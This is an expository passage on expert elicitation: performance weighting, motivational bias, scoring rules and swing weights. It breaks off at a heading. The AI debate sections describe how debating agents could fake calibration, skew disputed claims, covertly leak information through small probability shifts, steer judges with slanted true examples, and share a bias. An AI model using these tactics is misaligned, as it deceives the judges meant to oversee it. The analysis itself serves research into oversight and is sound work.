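Robert Clemen was the first to test performance weights on new questions. In 2008 he took 14 studies, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the test with more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but no significant difference in 40.

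Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. In their example, a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Both have earned equal weight, so their combined probability is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined probability of the missing tail falls to 0.32. Each removal gives more weight to the expert who thought the removed result less likely, and after ten tosses the combination looks about a hundred times less likely to be right than it was. The example shows that the test can be unfair, but not how much this affected Clemen's 14 studies.

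In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) tried a different split. According to Colson and Cooke, he took 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions each, divided each panel's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

In Colson and Cooke's own analysis of 33 studies, most of which reappear in the later set of 49, performance weights beat equal weights in 26. They also describe a study called San Diego, in which performance weights did worse than equal weights at every size of training set. With 80 per cent of the questions used for training, their score was less than half as high. The best expert in that study had a calibration score of only 0.03. Across all the studies, the quality of the best expert or two predicted the benefit of weighting better than the number of experts or questions did. Performance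 weighting helps little if nobody on the panel is good at judging uncertainty.

Bolger and Rowe (2015) make a more basic objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. They doubt that unequal weights will bring much benefit, because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is hard to construct. Cooke replied, in a paper also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they had ignored the large public record of how experts perform. They responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), insisting in the subtitle that only experimental evidence can settle the matter.

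The later cross-validation results show that the weights do more than fit the calibration questions. Bolger and Rowe's criticism still partly stands, because the studies were commissioned projects, not controlled experiments, and nobody has checked whether the weights led to better decisions. Hemming and colleagues applied performance weights to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that the weights can improve a combined judgment, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance. They think calibration questions are useful mainly as evidence of which combination to trust, even when that is the equal-weight one.

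### Calibration questions that share a surprise

The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the example of a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. If violence surged around the world that year, all eight true counts could exceed an expert's median estimates, and the formula would treat one missed development as eight separate mistakes.

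Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts to measure how often they would fail the standard test when questions are related. A correct test should give about 5 per cent of them a score below 0.05. With 100 strongly related questions, 68 per cent scored below 0.05. With ten questions, which is closer to normal practice, 14 per cent did.

His simplest correction replaces *N* with an effective number of questions. In three studies whose questions covered several regions and periods, he estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Martin's ten questions all came from one unusual audit and carried only as much information as six independent ones, his calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.029. That score is still below 0.05, but the evidence against him would be much weaker.

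The effect on published work is moderate. Calleo rescored 45 studies under different assumptions about how closely the questions were related. When he assumed that the effective number of questions was between half and four-fifths of the actual number, more than 5 per cent of the weight shifted between experts in 29 to 44 per cent of the studies, although the top expert usually stayed the same. His estimates for individual experts depend on how he models the relationships between questions. The estimate for one expert in a study of terrorism rose from 0.015 to 0.079 under his main assumptions, but only to 0.017 under another reasonable set.

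In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights didn't produce better forecasts and sometimes did slightly worse, because an unfairly harsh score still puts most of the weight on good experts, provided some of them still receive some weight. The correction therefore matters most when someone wants to interpret the score itself, for example to decide whether to trust a witness at all. The simulations also cast doubt on the cutoff, since weights without an optimized cutoff reduced forecast errors by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights, while weights with one brought little or no improvement.

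### Scoring AI debaters on what the judge can check

The judge of an AI debate has a similar problem to the regulator's. Two agents make claims about the system's error rate, and the judge knows too little pharmacology to evaluate them directly. Whoever runs the debate could give both agents calibration questions whose answers the judge can check, score their percentiles, and use the scores to weight their estimates of the error rate. The judge could then put the combined probability into the expected utility formula instead of relying on an impression of who argued better.

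A model can answer thousands of questions, whereas a person tires after a few dozen. But Calleo shows that more questions don't always provide more evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, then any number of them provides no more evidence than about 15 independent questions. A thousand questions about one hospital's records might therefore provide less evidence about an agent than 30 questions about different hospitals.

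Other obstacles become larger with AI agents. An agent that already knows the answers can fake good calibration by giving very narrow ranges and placing its percentiles so that the true answers fall in the four intervals in the right proportions. Human experts rarely remember an obscure figure from an old report, but the report may be in a language model's training data. The questions should therefore come from unpublished or future data. The organizers should also choose them, since an agent that picked its own checkable claims could build its record on easy ones.

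If the two agents are copies of the same model, their scores, and therefore their weights, will be nearly equal. The judge could still use the calibration score to decide how far to trust that model's stated probabilities. The standard formula also doesn't fit claims that are simply true or false. Cooke proposed a version for those, but Hanea and Nane note that it needs many more calibration questions and that analysts have rarely used it.

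In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted the idea to multiple-choice questions. Each language model gave a probability for every possible answer. They used 20 per cent of the questions in each subject for calibration and scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the correct answer. This score drops sharply when a model is confident and wrong. A model's weight in a subject was proportional to the exponential of its score there. Like Cooke's method, the scheme weights sources by their performance on calibration questions, but it does not use his product of calibration and information.

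The tests were MMLU, which is a broad set of exam questions, and the harder MMLU-Pro. One panel had three strong models, and the other had the same three plus four more of varying ability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the remaining questions.

| Panel and test | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.75 | 94.19 | 93.86 | 94.04 |
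| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.77 | 86.99 | 86.02 | 88.03 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.50 | 92.27 | 92.10 | 94.27 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 87.97 | 84.22 | 83.81 | 87.78 |

Weighting made little difference among similar models. In the mixed panel, it was more accurate than equal weights by about two points on MMLU and four on MMLU-Pro, although the best single model was just as accurate on MMLU-Pro. However, the weighted panel gave an incorrect answer with more than 70 per cent confidence on 1.8 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 3.3 per cent for the best model alone.

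These weights also vary much less than Cooke's. On MMLU-Pro as a whole, the average scores of the three leading models would give the strongest about 1.7 times the weight of the weakest, while Farah's weight was more than 200 times Martin's. More even weights reduce the risk that a few unlucky questions will strip a good witness of nearly all influence, but they also leave a bad witness with more influence.

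Zheng and Zhang then added unreliable participants. In one experiment, the panel combined three real models with five artificial ones, some of which were reliable in most subjects but confidently wrong about economics. With equal weights, the panel answered 67 per cent of the economics questions correctly. Weighting each model by its record across all subjects raised this to 85 per cent, and using separate weights for each subject raised it to 89 per cent.

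### From known answers to the disputed one

The economics experiment worked because there were economics questions with known answers. Without them, a participant that was wrong only about economics would have had an excellent record, and the weights would have increased its influence on the questions it got wrong. A policy debate can easily lack such questions. The judge needs help with the disputed claim because nobody can check it or any claim much like it.

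Hanea and Nane say that one of the classical model's main assumptions is that performance on calibration questions predicts performance on the questions that matter. Zheng and Zhang made this true by design by randomly dividing each subject's questions into a calibration set and a test set. They acknowledge that the weights may not generalize if the two sets differ. The 49 human studies have the same limitation because their test questions were also calibration questions.

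Some evidence suggests that skill at one task can fail to transfer to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Hanea and Nane also say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighboring subjects. In the prescription case, an agent might be excellent at predicting errors in pharmacies, where decades of records exist, but poor at predicting what a new AI system will do with patients whose records are incomplete.

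Training could widen this gap. If developers reward an agent for its calibration score, it will improve on the kinds of claims people can check, but the reward doesn't require it to improve on the others. An agent might also report honestly on claims people can check and skew its answer on the disputed claim to win the debate, and a track record offers little protection against this.

The regulator can reduce the problem by choosing calibration questions as close as possible to the disputed one, such as error rates from small trials of similar systems elsewhere. It can also continue scoring the agents after the decision. If it approves the system, it will eventually learn the true error rate and can update each agent's track record before the next debate. But if it keeps the present rules, it may never learn the rate, so an agent that won by exaggerating the danger would keep its good record.

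## Probabilities from people with a stake in the decision

Farah, the pharmacologist who earned nearly all the weight on the regulator's panel, had nothing to gain from the decision. Suppose she also advises a doctors' association whose members would lose fees if the system took over renewals. Her record on calibration questions would still earn her most of the weight, but she would have a reason to overstate the probability that the decision depends on.

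### Motivational and cognitive bias

*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes a structured interview that analysts at the Stanford Research Institute developed in the 1970s for getting probabilities from experts. The group's later handbook, *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), sorts biases by their source. A cognitive bias comes from how people process what they know. For example, they may give the latest news too much weight because it is the easiest to recall. A motivational bias comes from the rewards people expect for giving a particular answer, whether or not they notice the influence.

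In the manual's examples, motivational bias can raise or lower an estimate. A project manager may overstate how well a new project will perform to keep its funding, while a sales manager may understate next year's sales to make the forecast easier to beat. Experts may also give ranges that are too narrow because people in their position are expected to know the answer.

Analysts can correct some cognitive biases by explaining the logic or asking the question differently. Few people, for example, keep insisting that two events together are more likely than one of them alone. But Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, class every motivational bias as hard to correct. These biases don't require dishonesty, since people underestimate how long software projects will take even when nobody is pressing them for a short estimate.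 The bias that fits Farah is the tendency to skew probabilities in favor of a preferred option, for which they found only anecdotal evidence, such as risk assessments at Britain's environment department.

### When experts know who hired them

Forensic psychology has better measurements, because lawyers routinely hire experts for one side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, describes an experiment by Daniel Murrie and colleagues. Forensic professionals reviewed identical files in what they believed was a real case, and scored the offender on two standard risk-assessment tools. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that gap puts the average prosecution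 expert above about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that the gap was clearer on the tool that leaves more to the assessor's judgment. Their own experiment had a less clear result. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence that had influenced them most. The researchers scored each list from −1 (everything favored the defence) to +1 (everything favored the alleged victim). Half the participants followed the usual German procedure, and the other half used a matrix to test each piece of evidence against three competing explanations.

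| Hired by | Credibility, usual procedure | Credibility, matrix | Evidence score, usual procedure | Evidence score, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The credibility ratings did not differ significantly by hiring side (p = 0.06). The evidence scores differed by 0.19 between the defence and the alleged victim's lawyer, which was barely significant (p = 0.047). The hiring letters also stressed each side's case, so some of the gap may reflect what participants had read rather than loyalty to a client. Still, someone who checked only the experts' final ratings would have found no significant bias, even though the selection of evidence differed by hiring side, and evidence is most of what the judge of a debate hears.

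### Why a proper scoring rule stops working

A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability reports that is highest on average when the report is honest. The quadratic score is a common example. If an expert reports the probability *r*, and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the payment is 1 − (x − r)². An expert who believes the probability is *p* expects to receive:

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

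Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = p, and any other report leaves the expert worse off by (r − p)² on average.

Now suppose the expert also gains *b* for each unit of reported probability, because a higher figure makes a welcome decision more likely. Her expected total is the payment above plus *br*. It peaks where the cost of moving the report a little further equals the gain, at 2(r − p) = b, so her best report is:

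r = p + b/2

If Farah believes the probability of a high error rate is 0.3 and her *b* is 0.2, she does best by reporting 0.4. She loses 0.01 in score but gains 0.02 from the higher figure. The regulator then keeps the present rules because 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.375.

Often an expert cares only about the decision, not the exact probability reported. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely enough to move it to a banquet hall, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster gains nothing by raising the reported chance of rain from 10 to 20 per cent if the mayor still chooses the park. Farah is in the same position if all her benefit comes from keeping the present rules. She should then report either what she believes or a figure just above 0.375.

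| Farah's true estimate | Cost in score of reporting just above 0.375 | Regulator's loss if it keeps the present rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.076 | 22 |
| 0.20 | 0.031 | 14 |
| 0.30 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 0.001 | 2 |

If Farah's true estimate is 0.3, she gains by lying whenever the benefit to her is worth more than about 0.006 on the scale of the score. The penalty for lying shrinks as her true estimate approaches the threshold. Boutilier finds this somewhat reassuring, because near the threshold the two options are almost equally good and the decision maker loses little by choosing the wrong one. But this reassurance depends on the expert's stake being small. If *g* is the value to Farah of keeping the present rules, she will lie whenever her true estimate is within √g of the threshold. A *g* of 0.04 is enough to make her lie from 0.175 upwards, and the regulator can lose up to 16 points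 as a result.

### How well the remedies work

If the regulator knew that Farah's *b* was 0.2, it could subtract 0.1 from her report and recover the true 0.3. But a declaration of interests usually names an employer, not a value of *b*. If the regulator applied the same correction to an honest expert with the same employer, it would turn her sincere 0.4 into 0.3 and approve a system it should turn down. When experts care only about the decision, everyone who lies reports the same figure, just above 0.375, so subtraction cannot recover what they believe. Disclosure also misses biases that people don't know they have. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and trusted willpower and introspection to correct it.

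Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest splitting a question into parts and estimating each one realistically. A determined expert can still bias the result by shifting each part slightly. Suppose the error rate will be high only if many patients' records are incomplete (probability 0.6) and the system usually fails to notice (probability 0.5). Raising each figure by 0.07 lifts their product from 0.3 to 0.38, which is enough to reverse the decision. Otzipka and Volbert's matrix also split up a judgment, and it had no significant effect on either measure. Otzipka and Volbert review earlier experiments in which asking experts to consider both sides, or to work through alternative scenarios, did little or nothing. Splitting probably helps most when it leaves less room for discretion, as the more standardized risk tool did, or when someone else can check one of the parts.

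For all five motivational biases they list, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend consulting several experts with different points of view. They don't measure the effect, but an example shows why it could work. Suppose Martin, the other pharmacologist, also believes the probability is 0.3, but he consults for the system's maker and gains 0.2 for each unit by which he lowers his figure. He reports 0.2, Farah reports 0.4, and their average is 0.3, which is what they both believe. Adding Martin also makes Farah lose more by lying when only the decision matters to her. Even if he reports 0.3, she must go above 0.45 to pull the average over the threshold, which loses her 0.0225, four times what she would lose if she were the only expert.

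The average is correct only because the two stakes are equal. If Farah's *b* were 0.4 and Martin's only 0.05, they would report 0.5 and 0.275, and their average of 0.39 would still reverse the decision. A panel with someone from each side may not have balanced stakes either. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty who they would work for in capital cases. About 68 per cent would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 20 per cent would refuse all three. Another 9 per cent would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Those who turned down only the prosecution were the most opposed to the death penalty. These are survey answers rather than records of cases, but they suggest the two sides in a trial may draw on quite different pools of experts.

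Another approach is to take estimates only from people who don't stand to gain. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests match the decision maker's or are small in comparison. But the people who know the prescription system best probably work for the company that built it. Murrie's experiment also suggests that independence requires more than having no financial stake, because knowing which side had asked shifted the scores. The regulator could therefore commission estimates through an intermediary that doesn't reveal who wants them. Otzipka and Volbert's experiment offers only weak support for neutral appointment, because the evidence scores of the court's experts fell between those of the two sides but did not differ significantly from either. Independence matters for values too, since officials sometimes supply the values for judging their own project, as they did in the US nuclear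 waste repository analysis of 1986.

Paying experts according to what later happens can work if the payments are large enough. Quadrupling every payment in the regulator's quadratic score would halve the distance over which Farah is willing to lie, and so halve the regulator's worst loss. Analysts also use imaginary bets. After an expert gives a median, the analyst asks whether they would rather bet that the true value lies above or below it, for the same prize. Most experts strongly prefer one side, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that it is then easy to persuade them to move the median. This helps against wishful thinking, but an expert who is lying can claim to be indifferent.

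Boutilier's solution is to pay a proper score and deduct whatever the expert gains from the decision. Farah would receive her quadratic score, minus *g* if the regulator kept the present rules. Changing the decision would then earn her nothing, so she would again do best by reporting honestly. The regulator wouldn't have to announce its threshold in advance, as long as Farah could verify the decision afterwards, but it would have to know *g*. If it knows her stakes only to within δ, she can still gain up to 2δ by misreporting. She might also refuse to take part. Ensuring that she always takes part could require payments as large as her biggest possible stake, which no regulator would pay to a company that stood to gain millions from approval.

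The model also assumes that the regulator eventually observes the error rate, even if it doesn't approve the system for use. A small trial could measure the rate either way, but the regulator would have to commit to running the trial before hearing from Farah.

### Debaters whose stake is winning

An AI debater trained only to win is in a more extreme position than Farah because it receives no score for accuracy. A false number hurts its chances only if the opponent can expose the error and the judge can follow the explanation. The proposal for AI debate relies on both, since it assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

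Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested a version of the assumption on questions without a correct answer. They asked four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 300 mostly moral questions, five times each and again in different words. They treated a stable answer as the model's prior belief and kept the 145 questions on which all the models were consistent. The models then debated one another in three turns each, with a weaker model as judge.

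Before some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers had written this description to conflict with the model's earlier answer. The models often switched to the side the described judge would like, but they rarely switched when they had no description. This resembles motivational bias, because the position changed with the audience and not with the evidence. However, the instructions told the models that their goal was to convince the judge.

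During the debates, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier answer. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder, but the judge's own views could also explain it. The actual judge had no assigned personality, and it picked the same side of a given question in about 85 per cent of repeated debates, whoever was arguing. If the judge tended to share the debaters' views, which is likely on questions such as whether to take a bribe, debaters would do better on the side they believed because the judge believed it too. The researchers didn't measure the judge's views, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

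In a second result, another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments with their origin hidden and usually rated those against the debater's earlier answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This is harder to reconcile with the hope that honest arguments look better. A judge in the prescription debate who awarded points for clarity and evidence could therefore reward the agent arguing against its own estimate of the error rate.

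### True statements that steer the judge

A debater can also bias a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that points to maintenance failures. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about whether maintenance is to blame, which nobody debated.

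The analysis uses a mathematical model and includes no experiments on language models. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and the other may challenge any report. The judge checks a challenged report against samples and rejects it if the error exceeds a set tolerance. Suppose the reporting debater shifts every probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact it wants to convey. As long as each shift stays below a quarter of the tolerance, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. The information revealed about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until the fact is fully revealed. Halving the shift therefore doesn't stop the leak, because a debate four times as long makes up for the smaller shift.

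Rewarding accuracy is not enough to prevent this, because the benefit of conveying the hidden fact can outweigh the reward, just as Farah's fees outweighed her score. Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady drift. By their formula, a drift of a quarter of the tolerance becomes detectable over 256 rounds. A debater who drifts that much then wins at most one time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim wins at least three times in five. This method requires the judge to do more checking.

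The same test could work on ordinary forecasts. Nobody can tell from a single outcome that Farah's 0.4 should have been 0.3. But if she overstated 100 independent forecasts by 0.1 each, the gap between her average forecast and how often the events happened would be slightly more than twice what chance would typically produce. The test only detects systematic shifts in the numbers, so it can miss a selective choice of true examples that leaves the numbers unchanged.

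When a judge has to supply both probabilities and values, an agent can influence the values without disputing the probabilities. An agent defending the present rules could accept that the probability of a high error rate is 0.3 and illustrate the errors only with cases in which a child came to harm. If this led the judge to raise the weight on safety to 0.6, the present rules would win without the agent making a factual error. Holland and colleagues measure how much information reaches the judge but not how the judge uses it, so how often this strategy would succeed is an open question.

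### Whether opposed stakes cancel out

Debate has two advantages over a panel of human experts with opposing interests. Its designers can make the stakes exactly equal, because one agent's win is the other's loss, and they can use copies of the same model so that neither side is more skilled. Suppose each agent also received a quadratic score for its stated probability, and the judge averaged the two probabilities. Each agent would be willing to shift its report by at most the square root of what winning was worth to it. If the prizes were equal and both agents' true estimate was 0.3, the agent that favored approval could match any shift the other was willing to make with an equal shift in the opposite direction, and the average would stay below 0.375.

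Real debates depart from these conditions. In the study by Carro and colleagues, o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80 per cent of their debates when both spoke at once, even though each model argued both sides of every question. When the debaters took turns, the one that spoke second had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings. Designers can fix both problems by pairing equally capable models and having them speak simultaneously. They have less control over a judge who already leans one way. Equal stakes don't help there, because both agents will appeal to the same prejudice and only one of them will benefit.

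Opposition protects the judge best against claims that an opponent can show to be false, such as a misquoted error rate. Slanted examples are harder to counter, but an agent that is losing because of them has a reason to offer examples of its own. The judge may then hear a fairer selection, or may just be swayed by each set of examples in turn.

Giving two agents opposed stakes does not protect against a distortion that benefits both. Suppose training has left two copies of a model with a tendency to promote wider use of AI. To win, the agent defending the present rules still attacks the prescription system's error rate. But it can do so by arguing that the regulator should wait for a better AI system, without mentioning that more doctors would also shorten the queue. Its opponent has no reason to mention this either.

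## Eliciting value weights, and how the choice of attributes shifts them

The regulator can test its experts and allow for their interests, but so far it has simply assumed equal weights on safety and access. With p at 0.3, the decision reverses once the weight on safety passes about 0.547, only slightly above 0.5. A person's stated weight can shift that much even if their values stay the same, because it also depends on the range of outcomes each attribute covers and on how many parts the analyst divides an objective into.

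### The additive formula and its conditions

The utilities in the prescription case came from the additive formula:

u(x) = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(xᵢ), summed over all attributes

Here *xᵢ* is the level of outcome *x* on attribute *i*, *uᵢ* converts that level into a score from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is the attribute's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The scores must also reflect attitudes to risk. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, compares a project that would certainly kill half the fish in a stream with one that has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. The average loss is the same, but most people would prefer the certain loss of half. For them, saving half the fish should score more than 0.5.

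Adding weighted scores makes sense only if a person's preferences are independent in certain ways. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) sets out two conditions, which Keeney and Howard Raiffa covered at length in a 1976 textbook. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent if a person's trade-offs between the two don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. A single attribute is utility independent if the person's choices between gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on the levels of the others.

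With two attributes, each utility independent of the other, the utility function must have this form:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The constant *k₁* is the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and *k₂* is the reverse. If they add up to 1, the last term disappears and the formula is additive. (With three or more attributes, the choice again narrows to an additive or a multiplicative form if one attribute is utility independent of the others and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest.)

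An analyst could check this by asking the regulator to choose between a certain outcome, with safety at its best and access at its worst, and a gamble that puts both at their best or both at their worst. The constant for safety is the probability of the best outcome at which the regulator finds the two options equally attractive. Swapping safety and access in the certain outcome and asking again gives the constant for access. If the regulator answers 0.5 both times, the additive formula fits.

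Suppose it answers 0.6 both times, because securing either safety or access alone is worth more than half as much as securing both. Approval with a low error rate is then worth 84, which gives approval an expected utility of 58.8. The present rules have an expected utility of 60, so the decision reverses.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, notes that the independence conditions often fail and that analysts mostly don't check them. Keeney defends the simple forms on the grounds that they can be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly, and that more general forms require many more questions. That is reasonable for a decision with ten attributes and a clear winner, but the regulator has two attributes and a close decision, so the two extra questions are worth asking.

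### Asking about the swing

The claim that safety matters more than access has no definite meaning until someone says how much safety and how much access. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, illustrates the problem with a buyer choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price 70 per cent of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10 per cent each. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the totals, from cheapest to most expensive, are 7.0, 4.1 and 3.0. The cheapest car wins although it has the worst fuel economy and style and saves the buyer at most $200. The buyer may well care more about price than about style in general without thinking that $200 matters more than all the other differences combined.

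Swing weighting avoids this because its questions are about the range itself. To use it, the regulator has to measure its attributes in real units. Suppose it measures safety by the number of patients injured each year, which is 20 under the present rules, 60 if it approves a system whose error rate turns out to be low, and 120 if the rate turns out to be high. It measures access by the average wait for a renewal, which is nine days at worst and one day at best.

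The analyst first asks the regulator to imagine an outcome with every attribute at its worst level, so 120 patients are injured and everyone waits nine days. The regulator then says which attribute it would improve first if it could move only one to its best level. That swing from worst to best gets 100 points. The analyst asks how valuable the next swing is compared with the first, and continues until every attribute has points. Dividing each attribute's points by the total gives the weights. The regulator gives both swings 100 points, so each weight is one half. Daniel, who thinks patients are owed a human decision, would give 100 points each to safety and access and 50 to having a human decide, so his weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

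Another way to elicit the same weights is to ask an official how many extra injuries a year they would accept to cut the wait from nine days to one. If scores rise evenly across the range, equal weights imply an answer of 100. An official who is shocked by that figure has learned that one half was not the right weight. If the most they would accept is 50, the swing in access is worth half the swing in safety, so safety should have a weight of 2/3.

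Weights elicited in real studies do not always reflect the ranges of the attributes. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) mentions a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder was probably comparing public acceptance with money in general, though they may have meant the weights as stated.

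### When the range changes and the weight doesn't

If the range of an attribute changes, its weight has to change too. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the rule for doing this:

new wᵢ = Tᵢwᵢ / Σ Tⱼwⱼ, with the sum over all attributes

*Tᵢ* is the factor by which the range of attribute *i* has grown, measured in value to the person. Suppose someone proposes a third option for the regulator, approving the system without requiring its maker to report errors. At worst, 220 patients would be injured. The safety range grows from 100 injuries to 200 and the access range stays the same, so T = 2 for safety and T = 1 for access. The weight on safety should rise from 1/2 to (2 × 1/2) / (2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 2/3.

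| Outcome | Patients injured | Safety score, original range | Safety score, doubled range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Approve, low error rate | 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Approve, high error rate | 120 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the new weight, approval is worth 70.7 and the present rules 66.7. The lead is 4 points instead of 6 only because the scale has stretched, and approval is still the better option whenever p is below 0.375. If the regulator leaves the weight at 1/2, approval is worth 70.5 and the present rules 50, so the lead grows from 6 points to about 21. The regulator would then approve the system at any p below 0.615, even though the two options it is seriously considering have not changed.

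Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this adjustment. Twenty students weighted six attributes for choosing an apartment and six for siting a natural gas plant, with instructions to take the ranges into account. The researchers then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for new weights. Of the 40 new weights, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five stayed the same. Only one had the correct value. But the required changes were small, so ordinary inconsistency between two attempts could have hidden a real adjustment.

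Their second experiment used a larger change. The researchers gave 34 students a car buyer's weights, two-thirds on gas mileage and one-third on how heavy the car was. They then doubled the mileage of all three cars, from 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon to 20, 40 and 60. The rule gives a new weight of 0.8 for mileage, but 24 students said the weights should stay the same and only five gave the right answer. Another 35 students read instructions explaining that the weights should change. Fourteen of them changed the weights in the wrong direction and only seven in the right one.

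Some of those 14 may have had a good reason. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons over 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. The buyer's scores implied that every extra mile per gallon was equally valuable, but a student thinking about fuel bills could sensibly have lowered the weight on mileage.

Later studies measured how far people adjust. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and elicited weights both by asking directly for ratios and by a regression procedure, which infers weights from judgments of whole options. People adjusted too little under both methods, but they adjusted more under the regression procedure. Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of range sensitivity, which compares the actual change in an attribute's odds, w / (1 − w), with the change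 the theory requires. It is 0 if the weight doesn't change and 1 if it changes by the right amount. According to Monat, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In the regulator's case, the odds for safety should go from 1 to 2. At an index of 0.34 they would reach only 1.34, which is a weight of 0.57, and the regulator would approve the system at any p below 0.52.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct ratings of importance, swing weights and trade-off questions in two experiments. The table lists the index values Monat gives for these experiments and what they would mean for the regulator after the safety range doubles.

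| Method | Range sensitivity | Resulting safety weight | Regulator approves if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.50 | 0.615 |
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.581 |
| Swing | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.455 |
| Trade-off | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.420 to 0.453 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.67 | 0.375 |

Fischer's explanation is that people respond to the range when the method makes them compare a gain on one attribute with a gain on another, which rating "importance" doesn't require. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found swing and trade-off weights more sensitive to the range than direct ratios. Swing weighting therefore removes much, but not all, of the error. A drawback of trade-off questions is that in Fischer's experiments they gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

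Adjusting the weights too little often does no harm. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' new weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. The risk is greatest when two options are close in overall value and the attribute whose range changed has a large weight, as in the regulator's case.

### When one objective becomes two

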